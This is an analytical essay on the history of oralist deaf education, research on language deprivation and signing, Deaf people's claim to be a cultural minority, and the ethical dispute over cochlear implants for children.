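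The median reading age of Conrad's pupils was 9.0, so half of these teenagers read no better than an average nine-year-old. An American study of 17,000 pupils at about the same time found a median of 9.2. Almost half of Conrad's pupils with a hearing loss above 86 dB had no reading comprehension at all, as did about a quarter of the less deaf pupils. Turner quotes a lower median from Conrad, 7.6 for deaf school-leavers, which probably leaves out the partially hearing pupils.

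Pupils at oral schools read poorly, and most did not speak well either, so good speech could not justify the poor reading. About 70% had speech that was mostly too hard to understand, and only 10% had speech that their own teachers, who were used to it, found fairly easy to follow. Half of the pupils lip-read worse than an average hearing child with no training in it, although British schools had been teaching lip-reading for most of a century and the Milan delegates had cited former pupils who read lips with the greatest ease.

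Conrad's reading scores may even have overstated how well deaf pupils understood what they read. David Wood and his colleagues at Nottingham compared deaf pupils with hearing children of the same reading age and found that the two groups made different mistakes. When they had to fill a gap in a sentence, the deaf pupils were more likely to pick a word that merely looked or sounded like the right one, which suggests that they were often matching words without following the sentence. The researchers also observed reading lessons, where teachers kept stopping deaf pupils to correct their pronunciation or explain a word, so the pupils read too slowly to follow the meaning.

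Conrad's study had no comparable group of pupils taught in sign. He showed that the schools had not delivered what oralists promised, but he couldn't show that signing schools would have done better. An oralist could also blame late diagnosis, since some parents then didn't learn that their child was deaf until the child was two or three. In that case, earlier testing and better hearing aids might have rescued the method. In 1996 a British researcher, Lewis, reported much better reading among pupils taught orally. The University of Bristol page says Lewis's sample may not have been representative, and cites a 1998 review that found no evidence of improvement in twenty years. Jim Kyle, who maintained the page, was not a neutral judge, because he had worked with Conrad.

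Researchers also disagreed about how much signing helps with reading, though neither side argued that it does damage. Mayer and Wells argued in 1996 that a sign language cannot support advanced literacy, because its signs do not correspond to the words on the page. Swanwick and others replied that reading also draws on shared experience and an understanding of how language works, which children can get from signing.

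### How children miss a first language

Many of Conrad's school-leavers still could not read a simple text after about ten years of school. Research on language deprivation suggests that their difficulties began before they started school.

Young and colleagues put the best period for learning a first language between birth and about age five. Children need no lessons during this time, but they need to perceive a lot of language from people who use it well. A hearing baby gets this from speech, while a deaf baby with signing parents gets it from signing and develops vocabulary and grammar at about the same pace. A deaf baby in a speaking home perceives only part of what people say, even with good hearing aids. Parents who decide to sign are beginners at first and can offer only a little. Without enough of either language, the child may start school with no fluent language at all. Teachers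 then have to teach reading and arithmetic in a language the child doesn't yet know. Illingworth had seen this in Edinburgh's speech classes.

The effects of learning to sign late last into adulthood, so starting school later or staying longer does not remove them. The linguist Rachel Mayberry and others compared deaf adults who had learned to sign at different ages. Those who started late made more errors and understood less accurately, and additional years of practice made no consistent difference.

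In a review published in 2000, Morford and Mayberry found that people who were exposed to a sign language early also did better at learning other languages later, whether signed or spoken. This counts against the explanation that early signers signed well because they had put their effort into signing at the expense of English. A first language seems to give a child something to build the next one on. The Milan delegates had recommended keeping new pupils away from signers so that they would learn to speak, but for a child with no other language, this removed the best foundation for learning one.

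Most deaf children have hearing parents, so it matters a lot whether parents who are new to signing can sign well enough for their children to learn from them. Young and colleagues summarise several American studies of this question. Caselli and colleagues (2021) followed 78 deaf children, aged eight months to five and a half years, whose hearing parents were learning ASL. Children who started in their first six months had normal vocabulary growth for their age. Those who started between six months and three years understood as many signs as expected but produced fewer, and they were catching up fast. In a 2024 study of 44 such children by Berger and colleagues, those whose parents signed best had vocabularies normal for their age, even though the parents were less fluent than deaf signers.

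Results were less encouraging in a larger comparison of signing deaf children aged three to five. Of the 147 with hearing parents, 70 were two years behind in ASL, as were 50 of the 174 with deaf parents, so even having deaf parents does not guarantee good progress.

Parents who begin signing within six months of their child's birth are probably unusual. They had an early diagnosis, found someone to teach them and had time to learn, and any of these might help a child's vocabulary. Few studies follow early signers into adult life, so there is also little evidence for benefits at that age. Young and colleagues acknowledge this and think funders are partly responsible, because funders have spent far more on studies of hearing devices. The reviewers also have an interest in the outcome, as an organisation that campaigns for sign language commissioned their work. But they claim there is no good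 evidence that signing harms speech, which would be easy to refute if such evidence existed. Several of the studies they cite found that signing helped the speech of children with implants.

Newer research has looked beyond vocabulary. Deaf children who rely on listening and speech tend to fall behind hearing children in mathematics, but *Language Access is a Catalyst for Early Numerical Abilities* notes that deaf children of signing deaf parents show no comparable delay. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that the few recent studies to separate the age at which a child gets a language from whether it is signed or spoken generally find that only the age affects thinking skills.

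Language deprivation continued after oralism lost its authority. In *Deaf children's early sign language access*, Gale and Martin (2026) write that deaf children in America still reach kindergarten with delays caused by obstructed access to language, not by an inability to learn. In Britain, the great majority of hearing parents still choose speech alone.

### Hamburg, Vancouver and Rome

At the 1980 international congress in Hamburg, a century after Milan, opening speakers attacked the old resolutions. The delegates passed no replacements because they accepted that such a congress should not vote on teaching methods, since those attending were unlikely to represent the schools of their own countries. Gallaudet had made a similar complaint about the seats at Milan. The delegates did recommend that every deaf child should have a right to flexible communication, in whatever form or mixture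 met the child's needs.

Many Deaf people wanted an explicit rejection. Campaigners began pressing for one, and for a formal apology, in 2008, according to the World Federation of the Deaf's *21st International Congress on the Education of the Deaf (ICED)* (2011). They got most of this in Vancouver in July 2010. The organising committee and the local Deaf community wrote a joint statement, ICED's *A New Era* (2010), which rejected all the Milan resolutions that had kept sign languages out of schools and said that its authors "sincerely regret" the effects. A committee member read it to about 750 people, who cheered, and 600 participants had signed it by the end of the week.

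Responsibility for the third repudiation, which came from the congress in Rome in July 2025, is less clear. The text, the World Federation of the Deaf's *Declaration of the 24th International Congress on the Education of the Deaf* (2025), begins "We, the participants" and says that they adopted it on 11 July in Milan, although they were meeting in Rome. The European Union of the Deaf's *Global Deaf Organisations Renounce 1880 Milan Resolutions and Champion Sign Language Rights* (2025) instead says that the organisation issued it jointly with the World Federation of the Deaf and the Italian national association, ENS.

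The second account is more accurate. In opening remarks to the congress, which appear in the World Federation of the Deaf's *Joint Declaration*, the federation's president told delegates that the federation had drafted a declaration for them to sign at the closing ceremony. Three Deaf organisations issued it, and their announcements do not mention a vote. A research laboratory and a school in Rome organised the congress, according to ISTC-CNR's *ICED 2025*, and neither is listed among the issuers. Participants could sign the declaration, as could anyone else online. It is therefore not a resolution of the congress in the sense that the Milan resolutions were.

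The declaration renounces the Milan resolutions "fully and unequivocally" and asks governments to give deaf children sign language from birth and their families free lessons. But in the same opening remarks, the president said that some people at the congress still wanted sign languages "later, last, or not at all".

### What the reversal leaves open

The 160 votes in Milan and the 600 signatures in Vancouver are both poor evidence of how children learn, but studies have shown that two of the oralists' claims are false. Signing does not harm deaf children's language or thinking, and there is no good evidence that it harms their speech. Speech alone is not enough for most of them, at least with the schools and hearing aids of Conrad's time. Some deaf children have always learned to speak and read well without signing, and this research does not count against their parents' choice.

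No one refuted the belief that hearing is an advantage. Research on language deprivation provides a new argument for the deficit view, because a hearing baby in a hearing family acquires a language without anyone planning it, while a deaf baby in the same family depends on the parents learning a sign language. A supporter of the cultural view would answer that the problem is a shortage of signers, which the baby would not face in a deaf family. Both sides are right about the facts. Hull's point at Milan about the limited circle of signers also still stands.

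The Vancouver statement goes further than this evidence. It overstates the effect of the Milan resolutions by saying that they removed sign languages from schools around the world. It also condemns a "disability mindset" towards deaf people. But studies of reading and vocabulary cannot settle whether deafness is a disability, because someone could want every deaf child to sign from birth and still wish that the child could hear.

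Educators treated deaf people's fondness for signing as a bad habit, but the evidence now shows that the educators had the facts wrong. This is a good reason to take Deaf people's testimony seriously on other questions. It doesn't show that they are right to refuse treatment or to hope for a deaf child, because those preferences depend on other facts.

### Why the error lasted

The people who ran deaf education mostly consulted one another. In 1960s Britain, the universities that trained the teachers did most of the research on deaf education, and by far the most popular topic was the production and clarity of pupils' speech. In 1964 the government set up a committee to consider "the place, if any" of signing and fingerspelling in schools. In its 1968 report, known as the Lewis Report, the committee said there was too little research to decide and asked for more, but so few schools used signs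 that there was little to study. The British deaf association complained that the committee had given little weight to the evidence of deaf people, which came from "their own bitter experiences".

New teachers rarely heard the case for signing. Miranda Pickersgill, who trained at Manchester in 1972–73, told Turner that any mention of signing was dismissed on her course and that the trainees believed they would be saving deaf children. The assessors who watched her teach did not seem to care whether the children could understand her.

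The schools' results should have raised doubts, but teachers could attribute a bad result to the pupil. Kinsey's list of children unsuited to speech had given them a way to do this. Nearly a century later, van Uden still thought that signs were "only to be used when no other form of communication is possible". Under a rule like this, children who learn to speak count as successes for the method and the rest are deemed unsuitable for it, so no result can count against it.

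The rule also made signing look bad. Children who moved to signing after failing at speech had already lost years in which they could have learned a first language, so many signed and read poorly. A visitor who compared them with the children still in speech classes would have associated signing with low ability. Modern researchers can make the same mistake. Young and colleagues warn that many studies compare signing children with speaking children without checking when the signing children began to sign.

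When deaf and partially hearing children failed to learn to read, Conrad blamed the teachers rather than the pupils, writing that "we do not know how to teach" them.

Asking deaf people sooner would have helped, though they would not all have agreed. Carbonera, one of the deaf members at Milan, had supported speech teaching. Van der Hulst and Sandler note that some signers still believe their own language is not a real one, because hearing teachers have repeatedly told them so.

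## How did Deaf people resist, and does the claim to be a cultural minority hold?

On 25 August 1880, deaf Americans met in Cincinnati for the first National Convention of Deaf-Mutes. The chairman, Edmund Booth, said they had come to discuss the needs of deaf people "as a class", according to Lissner (2021). In 1889 the organisation they founded took the name National Association of the Deaf (NAD).

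The National Association of the Deaf's *Our History* page calls the Milan congress the catalyst for the association's founding, and its statement *Standing Our Ground* (2026) also puts the founding after the congress. That can't be right, because the congress opened on 6 September, twelve days after the Cincinnati meeting. But the founders did see pure oralism as a threat to deaf children's learning and to deaf teachers' jobs, according to the historian Jack Gannon, quoted by ASL University, a website for people learning to sign. Some schools had begun turning to speech well before Milan, so deaf leaders already had reason to be alarmed.

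### Signing outside the classroom

The NAD could not keep oralism out of American schools, but oralists failed to impose it elsewhere. In *Signs of Resistance*, a history of Deaf Americans before the Second World War, Burch (2002) argues that most Deaf people fought oralism by ignoring it. They signed, married one another and spent their free time together. One school superintendent admitted that pupils at oral schools "bootleg" signs among themselves, and many of these pupils joined Deaf clubs as adults and picked up signing there. Members of the Los Angeles Silent Club, which met every Saturday night, put on skits mocking oral teachers.

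The NAD also campaigned against discrimination. In 1906 the federal Civil Service Commission barred deaf people from applying for government jobs, and the NAD and its hearing allies helped persuade President Theodore Roosevelt to lift the ban.

George Veditz, the association's seventh president, worried that signing was deteriorating because oral schools no longer employed the deaf teachers who signed best. The NAD raised $5,000 to film the remaining master signers. In 1913 Veditz gave a speech of about fifteen minutes in one of the films. The Library of Congress' *The Preservation of Sign Language* (2018) describes the speech as a landmark of deaf culture.

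Veditz (1913), in *The Preservation of the Sign Language*, told his audience that French deaf people had watched for 33 years as teachers took signs out of their schools. He compared them to a man in chains watching another walk free. He said "false prophets" were now telling Americans that their schools were wrong too, and called sign language "the noblest gift God has given to deaf people". As evidence that American deaf people were happier and more successful, he said that the French and Germans freely admitted it, which would not have convinced an oralist. But researchers later confirmed a claim he had made in 1910, when he told the NAD's convention that deaf people guarded "a language different and apart from any other in common use". Stokoe published his analysis fifty years after that speech.

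The films circulated so widely among Deaf clubs that the prints wore out. They also promoted the style of signing taught at Gallaudet's college over others. Educated Deaf leaders wanted to preserve that style, and some of them despised the signs that children invented in oral schools.

### Deaf President Now

By 1988 the college had become Gallaudet University, and in 124 years it had never had a deaf president. When the post became vacant, 87 people applied and the search committee chose three finalists. Two were deaf: Harvey Corson, who ran the Louisiana School for the Deaf, and I. King Jordan, a dean at Gallaudet. On 6 March the trustees chose the third, Elisabeth Zinser, a hearing administrator at the University of North Carolina.

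Hundreds of students marched to the hotel where the trustees were meeting, stopping cars and buses on the way, as WETA's *Gallaudet Students Push for a Deaf President* (2021) recounts. The board's chair, Jane Spilman, was not fluent in sign language. Some people reported that she told the crowd deaf people were not ready to function in a hearing world, though Gallaudet University notes that she denied saying it. The students, with support from staff and alumni, shut down the campus and made four demands:

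- Zinser should resign, and the board should appoint a deaf president.
- Spilman should step down as chair.
- Deaf people should hold 51% of the seats on the board.
- Nobody should suffer reprisals for taking part.

Within a week, Zinser and Spilman had resigned, Jordan was president, and the board had a deaf chair. Gallaudet University describes all four demands as met, although the deaf majority on the board was still only a pledge.

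The student president, Greg Hlibok, told *USA Today* that deaf people were "more of an ethnic group" than a handicapped one. The protest doesn't settle which they are, because disabled people have also demanded control of institutions that others run for them. Blind Americans, for instance, picketed the meetings of a national council that accredited services for the blind and complained that it refused to hear blind witnesses. The protest did show that many people had underestimated what deaf people could do. More than 100 deaf people had doctorates by then, and the trustees had two deaf finalists to choose from.

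### The case for a minority

Carol Padden, who translated Veditz's speech, and Tom Humphries, also a deaf scholar, gave the cultural view one of its best-known statements in *Deaf in America* (1988). They studied Deaf people's stories, jokes and habits of thought, as anthropologists do with other peoples. For example, an English speaker who calls someone "very hard of hearing" means that the person hears badly, but the corresponding ASL phrase can describe someone who hears rather well. This is because signers treat being Deaf as the norm, and "very" means that the person is far from it.

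Harlan Lane, a hearing psychologist, used this kind of evidence to make a political argument. *Constructions of Deafness* (Lane, 1995) argues that society can treat deafness as a disability or treat Deaf people as a linguistic minority, and that each choice gives different people authority over deaf children. The argument for calling Deaf people a minority is that they share a natural language, have their own norms and institutions, pass these on to new generations, and are disadvantaged mainly by other people.

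The research that Stokoe began established that Deaf people have a language. There is also plenty of evidence that they have norms and institutions. Burch describes Deaf churches, newspapers, sports teams, and homes for elderly people who would otherwise have had nobody to sign with. Deaf people also set up a fraternal society to insure themselves when insurers refused to cover them. Lane cites an estimate that 90% of Deaf Americans who marry choose a Deaf partner. He also asked signers for examples of people described by the ASL sign closest in meaning to "disabled". They mentioned wheelchair users and blind people, but not deaf people, and everyone disagreed when he suggested including them.

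How Deaf culture is passed to new generations is more contentious, because most deaf children have hearing parents. A group can be a cultural minority even if its members would be better off hearing, so people who want to show that deafness is not a lack at all also need to argue that its disadvantages come from other people.

Lane supports that claim partly with surveys. In one, more than eight in ten Deaf adults said they would not want an implant operation to let them hear. When the magazine *Deaf Life* asked its subscribers, 87% of those who replied said they did not consider themselves handicapped. People who subscribe to a magazine about Deaf life are likely to be happy with that life, so the second figure is weak evidence about deaf people in general. A person can also be content and still face disadvantages. The surveys are better evidence against the assumption that Deaf adults long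 to hear.

### Audism and colonialism

In the 1970s Humphries coined the word *audism* for the belief that being able to hear, or behaving as hearing people do, makes a person superior. Lane and others extended the term to institutions that hearing people run on that assumption. A rule that keeps deaf people out of teaching because they cannot correct a pupil's speech would count as audist in this wider sense. Someone can think hearing is useful without being an audist, just as someone can think height is useful in basketball without thinking tall people are superior.

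Lane also argued that audiologists, surgeons and special educators have an interest in describing deafness as a problem, because they make a living from treating it. He called these professions "troubled-persons industries", a phrase he took from a sociologist. Their interest is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Deaf organisations also have an interest in recruiting deaf children.

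Paddy Ladd, a Deaf British scholar, compared oralism to colonialism. *Deafhood* (Ladd, 2005) defines this colonialism by policies intended to eradicate or marginalise sign languages and Deaf cultures. Ladd uses "Deafhood" for the process by which deaf people work out for themselves what being Deaf means, instead of accepting an account of what they lack. The comparison with colonialism fits schools where hearing staff forbade the children's language and dismissed adults who used it. It fits families less well, because colonisers are not usually the parents of the people they colonise, and most hearing parents who chose speech hoped to talk to their own child.

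### Martha's Vineyard

If other people cause the disadvantages of being deaf, most of those disadvantages should disappear in a place where everybody signs. Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, came close to that. The early settlers carried a recessive gene for deafness, and their descendants often married one another. Over time, about one islander in 155 was born deaf, compared with roughly one in 5,700 people in the United States. In one neighbourhood of the town of Chilmark, the figure reached one in four.

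The anthropologist Nora Groce reconstructed life on Martha's Vineyard in *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985), using records and interviews with elderly islanders. Hearing children in the areas with many deaf people learned to sign. Hearing adults signed to each other between fishing boats, even when no deaf person was present. Deaf islanders fished, farmed, held town offices and mostly married hearing people. Groce's informants did not think of them as a group, and one insisted that they had not been handicapped, just deaf.

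This is strong evidence that much of the isolation deaf people experience elsewhere comes from hearing people's inability to sign. Ahad Ha'am goes further, concluding that deaf people lacked no capacity where society included them. But a deaf fisherman in fog still could not have heard a shout or a bell, however well his neighbours signed. Groce showed that deaf islanders took part in island life, but she did not measure whether they were as well off as hearing islanders in every other respect.

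The evidence also came almost entirely from hearing people remembering neighbours from decades before. The last islander with the inherited deafness died in 1952, so Groce could not interview anyone who had it. Deaf islanders may have remembered more friction than the hearing ones did. The kind of work people did also mattered, because fishing and farming demand less conversation with strangers than most jobs in a modern city.

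The island also does not show that other places could do the same. When one person in 155 is deaf, nearly everyone has a deaf relative or neighbour, and so has a reason to sign. Most hearing people today could learn a sign language and then go years without using it. Even on the Vineyard, signing died out after islanders began marrying people from the mainland and fewer deaf children were born.

The island is an awkward example for supporters of the cultural view in another way. Deaf islanders could talk to everybody, so they seem to have had little separate Deaf life and no need for clubs of their own. This suggests that some of what Deaf people value about their community grew up in response to exclusion. If a society removed all the barriers, Deaf people might have fewer reasons to belong to the community.

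### Deaf gain

Dirksen Bauman and Joseph Murray, two scholars at Gallaudet, developed the idea of *Deaf gain* in the 2000s as a counterpart to "hearing loss". They argue that deaf people and their languages contribute something to human life that would be missing without them. They took inspiration from the British performance artist Aaron Williamson, who went deaf and wondered why all his doctors had told him he was losing his hearing and none had told him he was gaining his deafness.

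Experiments on vision are the most common scientific evidence for this. The review *Compensatory Plasticity in the Deaf Brain* describes a study by Neville and Lawson in which deaf participants reported the direction of moving objects at the edge of their vision more accurately than hearing participants. Later studies also found an advantage at the edge of vision, but none at the centre.

Signing might explain this. Signers usually watch each other's faces and see the hands out of the corner of the eye. *Peripheral Visual Reaction Time Is Faster in Deaf Adults* cites an experiment in which deaf adults understood ASL signs at least 45 degrees from where they were looking. To separate the effects of signing from those of deafness, researchers compare four groups: deaf and hearing people who sign, and deaf and hearing people who don't.

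The 2009 study *Is Visual Selective Attention in Deaf Individuals Enhanced or Deficient?* used this design. Participants had to identify something in the centre of a screen while locating a target near the edge among distractors. Deaf people did better at this whether or not they signed, so deafness seemed to be the cause. On two easier training tasks, however, deaf people who did not sign needed to see the image for a few milliseconds longer than everyone else. The researchers connected this with earlier findings about deaf children who lacked full access to language. Signing did seem to help in a 2017 test of reactions to lights in the far periphery. Hearing sign language interpreters reacted faster than other hearing adults, though deaf adults were faster still.

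The advantage does not extend to eyesight in general. *Does a Flatter General Gradient of Visual Attention Explain Peripheral Advantages* cites several studies that found no difference between deaf and hearing people on basic tests of brightness, contrast and motion, as long as the tests made few demands on attention. Deaf people seem to spread their attention more widely, but *Reduced attentional inhibition for peripheral distractors of angry faces* and earlier studies found that things at the edge of vision also distract them more. The results also depend on the task. *The Cross-Modal Effects of Sensory Deprivation on Spatial and Temporal Processes*, a 2019 review, describes a failed replication in which participants were told to concentrate more on the centre.

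So deafness seems to bring one advantage, but it is too small to be a reason to go deaf. It probably makes up for some of what hearing people learn from sounds behind or beside them. Other benefits that people describe as Deaf gain come from sign languages, and hearing people can get those by learning to sign. Linguists' discovery that human language does not need speech improved everyone's understanding of language, but it does not make any particular deaf person's life better.

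### Can people belong to a culture their parents don't share?

Burch writes that Deaf people "are not born into" their culture and usually enter it later, often at school. Thomas Fox, the son of Irish and Scottish immigrants in New York, went deaf at ten. He entered a school for the deaf in 1874 and felt that "a marvelously new life opened itself". In 1880 he attended the NAD's first convention. Jordan, Gallaudet's first deaf president, lost his hearing at 21.

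Lane accepted that Deaf people usually pass on their language through friends and schoolmates, but replied that every linguistic minority is unusual in some way. Chinese Americans increasingly marry outside their group, for example, and many Native American languages are dying out. This is a good answer in the case of adults such as Fox, who had Deaf friends, a Deaf language and a Deaf career. It would be strange to deny that he had a Deaf culture just because his parents didn't.

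The claim to be a cultural minority is less convincing for babies. Lane held that a deaf child of hearing parents already belongs to the linguistic minority, because the child's main language must be a signed one and the child will eventually join the Deaf community. That is a prediction, and it may prove false if the parents give the child enough spoken language. Deaf adults can fairly argue that the child would gain from joining them and that their own experience is relevant to the decision, but they can't claim the child as a member by heritage, as Deaf parents can.

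### Who counts as Deaf?

Many deaf people reject Deaf culture, and far more have never encountered it. Lane responded by limiting the claim to people who belong to what signers call the DEAF-WORLD. He agreed that an adult who goes deaf through age or illness has a disability. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it then covers only a small fraction of people with hearing loss. The NAD, by contrast, now uses "Deaf" as an umbrella term that includes hard of hearing people, while describing its community as a minority rooted in ASL. It can't assume that this description fits everyone the term covers.

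Deaf organisations also kept some deaf people out. Early Deaf leaders wanted hearing Americans to see them as respectable citizens, and Burch argues that this led them to discriminate against other deaf people. In 1925, after a Black couple tried to attend its conference in Cleveland, the NAD voted unanimously to restrict membership to white people. Women could not vote in the association until 1964. Deaf people can still have a culture despite these exclusions, since many cultures have excluded people who shared their language, but the exclusions show that a minority's leaders can't always be relied on to say what all its members want.

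### Disability rights

The National Association of the Deaf defends disability law while insisting that being Deaf is not a defect. Its *Public Policy & Civic Action* page includes a 2025 update on attacks by 17 states on Section 504, the part of a 1973 law that bars federally funded organizations from discriminating against disabled people. Critics ask how Deaf people can reject the label "disabled" and still claim this law's protection.

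Lane thought Deaf people should eventually do without disability law. He wanted other laws to provide interpreters and protect Deaf workers, and pointed out that the federal office for bilingual education had refused for decades to fund schools with many pupils who used ASL. But using existing disability law is not dishonest. Many disability activists also hold that barriers in society are what disable people, so a Deaf person can claim disability rights without accepting the deficit view.

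Lane wanted to separate Deaf people more sharply from disabled people. The disability activist Vic Finkelstein had argued that every disabled person would welcome an operation to remove their impairment, while no Black person would want one to change what set them apart. Lane answered that most Deaf people would refuse too, which made them more like Black people. His answer didn't challenge Finkelstein's generalisation about other disabled people. Some of them would also refuse, and their refusal wouldn't prove that they weren't disabled.

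Lane also conceded that the grandchildren of immigrants often learn English before they start school, while the deaf grandchildren of deaf people find it no easier to learn than their grandparents did. Deaf people need interpreters more than most other minorities do, and for longer. Part of the reason is that they can't overhear English, and better treatment by hearing people would not change that. Deaf people can therefore be a linguistic minority and also have a disability, in the ordinary sense that not hearing makes some things harder for them.

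The two descriptions can still lead to different policies. Many disability campaigners want to close special schools and teach disabled children alongside everyone else. For Deaf people, those schools are where most children learn to sign and meet others like themselves. Lane wrote that deaf children in ordinary classrooms were "drowning in the mainstream".

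## Why were cochlear implants for children disputed, and what have they achieved?

On 27 June 1990, the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the Cochlear Corporation to sell its implant for deaf children aged two to seventeen. Adults who had lost their hearing could already get one, and Deaf organisations objected little to that, but they did object to giving it to young children. A child who learned to hear and speak with an implant might never need the schools and clubs where earlier generations had become part of Deaf culture.

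### From microphone to nerve

In a hearing ear, sound moves fluid in the cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear. Hair cells along the tube turn the movement into signals in the auditory nerve. High notes mostly excite cells near the entrance of the tube and low notes excite cells near the far end, so the brain can tell pitch partly from which nerve fibres are active. In most people who are born deaf, the hair cells are missing or don't work. A hearing aid only makes sounds louder, so it helps little if too few cells can detect them.

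A cochlear implant bypasses the hair cells. As the law professor Ouellette explains in *Hearing the Deaf* (2011), a microphone outside the ear picks up sound, and a processor turns it into a coded signal. A transmitter sends the signal through the skin to a receiver implanted under it. The receiver converts the signal into pulses of current and sends them to a row of electrodes inside the cochlea. High-pitched sounds go to electrodes near the entrance and low-pitched sounds to deeper ones, roughly as in a hearing ear. According to *Cochlear Implants* (2003), a report by ASHA, the American association of speech and hearing professionals, the current stimulates the surviving nerve fibres. Someone without a working auditory nerve therefore gains little.

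Cochlear implants provide a much cruder sense of sound than natural hearing. The device that the FDA approved in 1990 had 22 channels in place of about 3,500 inner hair cells, and current from one electrode spreads to nerve fibres that neighbouring electrodes are supposed to stimulate. Many users can follow one person talking in a quiet room, but have much more trouble with music or with conversation in a noisy café. When users take off the external part, they are as deaf as they were before surgery, and sometimes deafer, because the operation can destroy their remaining hearing.

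Adults who used to hear can use memory to fill in some of what an implant's signal lacks. A child born deaf has no such memory and must learn a language from the signal itself, during the few years when children learn a first language easily. Surgeons have therefore operated on younger and younger children. In 2000 the FDA lowered the minimum age for one device to twelve months, and the American Academy of Otolaryngology—Head and Neck Surgery's *Cochlear Implants* (2020) supports implants for suitable children from nine months, when they are too young to have an opinion about the operation.

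### The protest of 1991

In February 1991, the board of the National Association of the Deaf approved a statement against the FDA's decision to approve cochlear implants for children. A task force chaired by Harlan Lane wrote the statement, *Cochlear Implants in Children* (1991), which called the FDA's decision unsound "scientifically, procedurally, and ethically".

The FDA had relied on the manufacturer's report on 200 children. According to the NAD, there was no evidence that children deaf from an early age would do better at understanding speech, learning English or schoolwork with an implant than with hearing aids or no device. Nobody had studied the long-term risks, or what sort of life these children would have as deaf adults with implants.

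Karen Kirk, an implant researcher, later conceded that the earliest results in children had been "really very modest", in a government teleconference transcribed in the CDC's *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001). The first children to receive implants were usually over five and completely deaf. They could pick up the rhythm of speech and some vowels, but understood very little by listening alone. The NAD was right to call the evidence thin in 1991, but it also predicted that children who had gone deaf early would rely on signing at school and in much of their lives, and that many or most would join the Deaf community.

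The procedural complaint was easier to justify. The FDA had formally consulted ear doctors, speech scientists, manufacturers and parents, but no organisation of deaf people. The NAD attributed this to either gross ignorance or a deliberate offence against American values. Even strong supporters of implants could agree that deaf adults had relevant experience of growing up deaf.

The NAD objected on ethical grounds to invasive surgery that would not save a child's life. It added that deaf adults overwhelmingly turned the device down when offered it. This is weaker evidence against implanting children than it seems, because a Deaf adult already has a language and friends who use it, and would gain much less from an implant than a baby would. We also can't infer from an adult's refusal what the same person would have wanted after growing up with an implant.

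The NAD also argued that society should not alter children biologically to move them from a minority into the majority, even if this made their lives easier. Most people would agree in the case of race. But changing a child's skin colour would help only because other people are prejudiced, whereas being able to hear a car coming would help a child even if nobody were prejudiced.

The NAD asked the FDA to withdraw its approval. It also asked hospitals to refuse to operate on children who had gone deaf early and to give their parents a copy of the statement.

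By 2000 the NAD had dropped these demands. In a new statement, reproduced in the CDC transcript, it respected parents' right to choose an implant and called the device a tool, "not a cure". It said that many people with implants signed and took part in Deaf life. It still said parents had reasonable grounds to decline, because good results in people who had once heard could not be generalised to children who never had. It urged parents who chose surgery to keep signing, and asked for long-term research that manufacturers did not control.

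### Unproven surgery and a double contradiction

The argument grew bitter between the two statements. In *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children*, Balkany, Hodges and Goodman (1996) complained that some Deaf leaders were calling doctors unethical and implants "child abuse". They accused these leaders of contradicting themselves by denying that deafness was a disability while wanting disability benefits, and by saying both that implants did not work and that they worked well enough to wipe out deafness. Balkany and his colleagues argued that a child's best interests come before those of an interest group, and that parents should judge what those best interests are.

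Lane and Ben Bahan, a Deaf scholar at Gallaudet, replied in a paper with the same main title, *Ethics of cochlear implantation in young children* (Lane and Bahan, 1998). They argued that the surgery was still unproven for its main purpose, helping children acquire language, and that nobody had assessed its psychological, social and linguistic risks. They therefore considered it innovative surgery, and argued that doctors need stronger evidence before operating on small children, who can't agree to take part in an experiment as adults can. They also held that Deaf people's values should be considered alongside those of the majority in judging the operation. And they doubted that ear specialists could both implant deaf children and protect Deaf culture, as some of the specialists' leaders said they wanted to.

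The charge about disability benefits fails because Deaf people can claim them without accepting the deficit view. There is also no contradiction in fearing that an implant will do little for the child and still harm the Deaf community. Lane and Bahan said that *perfect* implants would reduce the number of Deaf people, which is consistent with saying that the implants of 1998 did little for language. Even a poor implant could reduce the number of signers if parents who hoped for speech kept their child away from signing.

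However, if the evidence for implants improved, critics could no longer object that they were unproven. Critics would then have to rely on the objection about Deaf culture alone.

### Can a culture's survival count against a child?

The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Neil Levy disagreed about cochlear implants for children. Sparrow's *Defending Deaf Culture* (2005) starts by arguing that a child with the implants of the time might never follow speech well and, if the parents avoided signing, might not learn to sign fluently either. That child would be stuck "between cultures", which the paper says Deaf and hearing people alike should regard as a disaster.

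Sparrow then imagines a "bionic ear" that gives perfect hearing. On what he calls the liberal view, a culture is valuable because it gives people choices, so a child should grow up in the culture that offers the most. The hearing world offers more, if only because it is bigger, so on this view even Deaf parents would wrong their child by refusing the device. On the communitarian view, people can judge choices only by the values they already hold, which come largely from their own culture. A Deaf mother may sincerely think that a deaf child has more choices *worth having* among Deaf people, and hearing parents have as much right to think the opposite. Sparrow concludes that each set of parents should decide for their own child.

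This would still end Deaf culture. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and Sparrow expects the vast majority of them to choose the device. The Deaf community would then shrink until even Deaf parents had reason to choose it. He therefore objects to governments funding the research, because he thinks a government should avoid taking sides between its citizens' cultures. Developing a bionic ear would make Deaf culture disappear, while leaving it undeveloped would not harm hearing culture. He says hearing parents could fairly protest if a government banned an existing treatment, but they have a weaker claim that it must develop a new one. He presents this as a reason against funding that other considerations might outweigh.

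Levy (2007), in *Must Publicly Funded Research Be Culturally Neutral?*, argued that parents have a stronger claim than a community to decide which culture a child joins, and that a government which refused to fund implants would deny hearing parents the means to act on that claim. The child's claim to an open future also limits what any parent may choose. Levy thought that if Deaf culture died out because of implants, this would be sad in some ways but not tragic, since the children who might have joined it would have more opportunities elsewhere.

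Levy cites Deaf people's poor socioeconomic outcomes as evidence that deafness narrows a child's future. This argument is weak, because bad schooling and discrimination could explain much of the gap. He made a better one in *Reconsidering Cochlear Implants* (2002). Most children who would go without implants have hearing parents. They are not members of Deaf culture and owe it no more than anyone else does, yet they would bear the burden of preserving it.

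Sparrow doesn't have a good reply to that. He weighs the wishes of hearing parents against those of Deaf adults, but gives little separate weight to what the deaf child could gain. Deaf adults have a real interest in having other people to sign with, and "sad" understates what a 60-year-old signer would lose if there were no next generation of signers. Society could owe them a good deal, such as interpreters, clubs and sign language teaching for any family that wants it, but it is much harder to see how it could owe them a new generation of signers drawn from other people's children.

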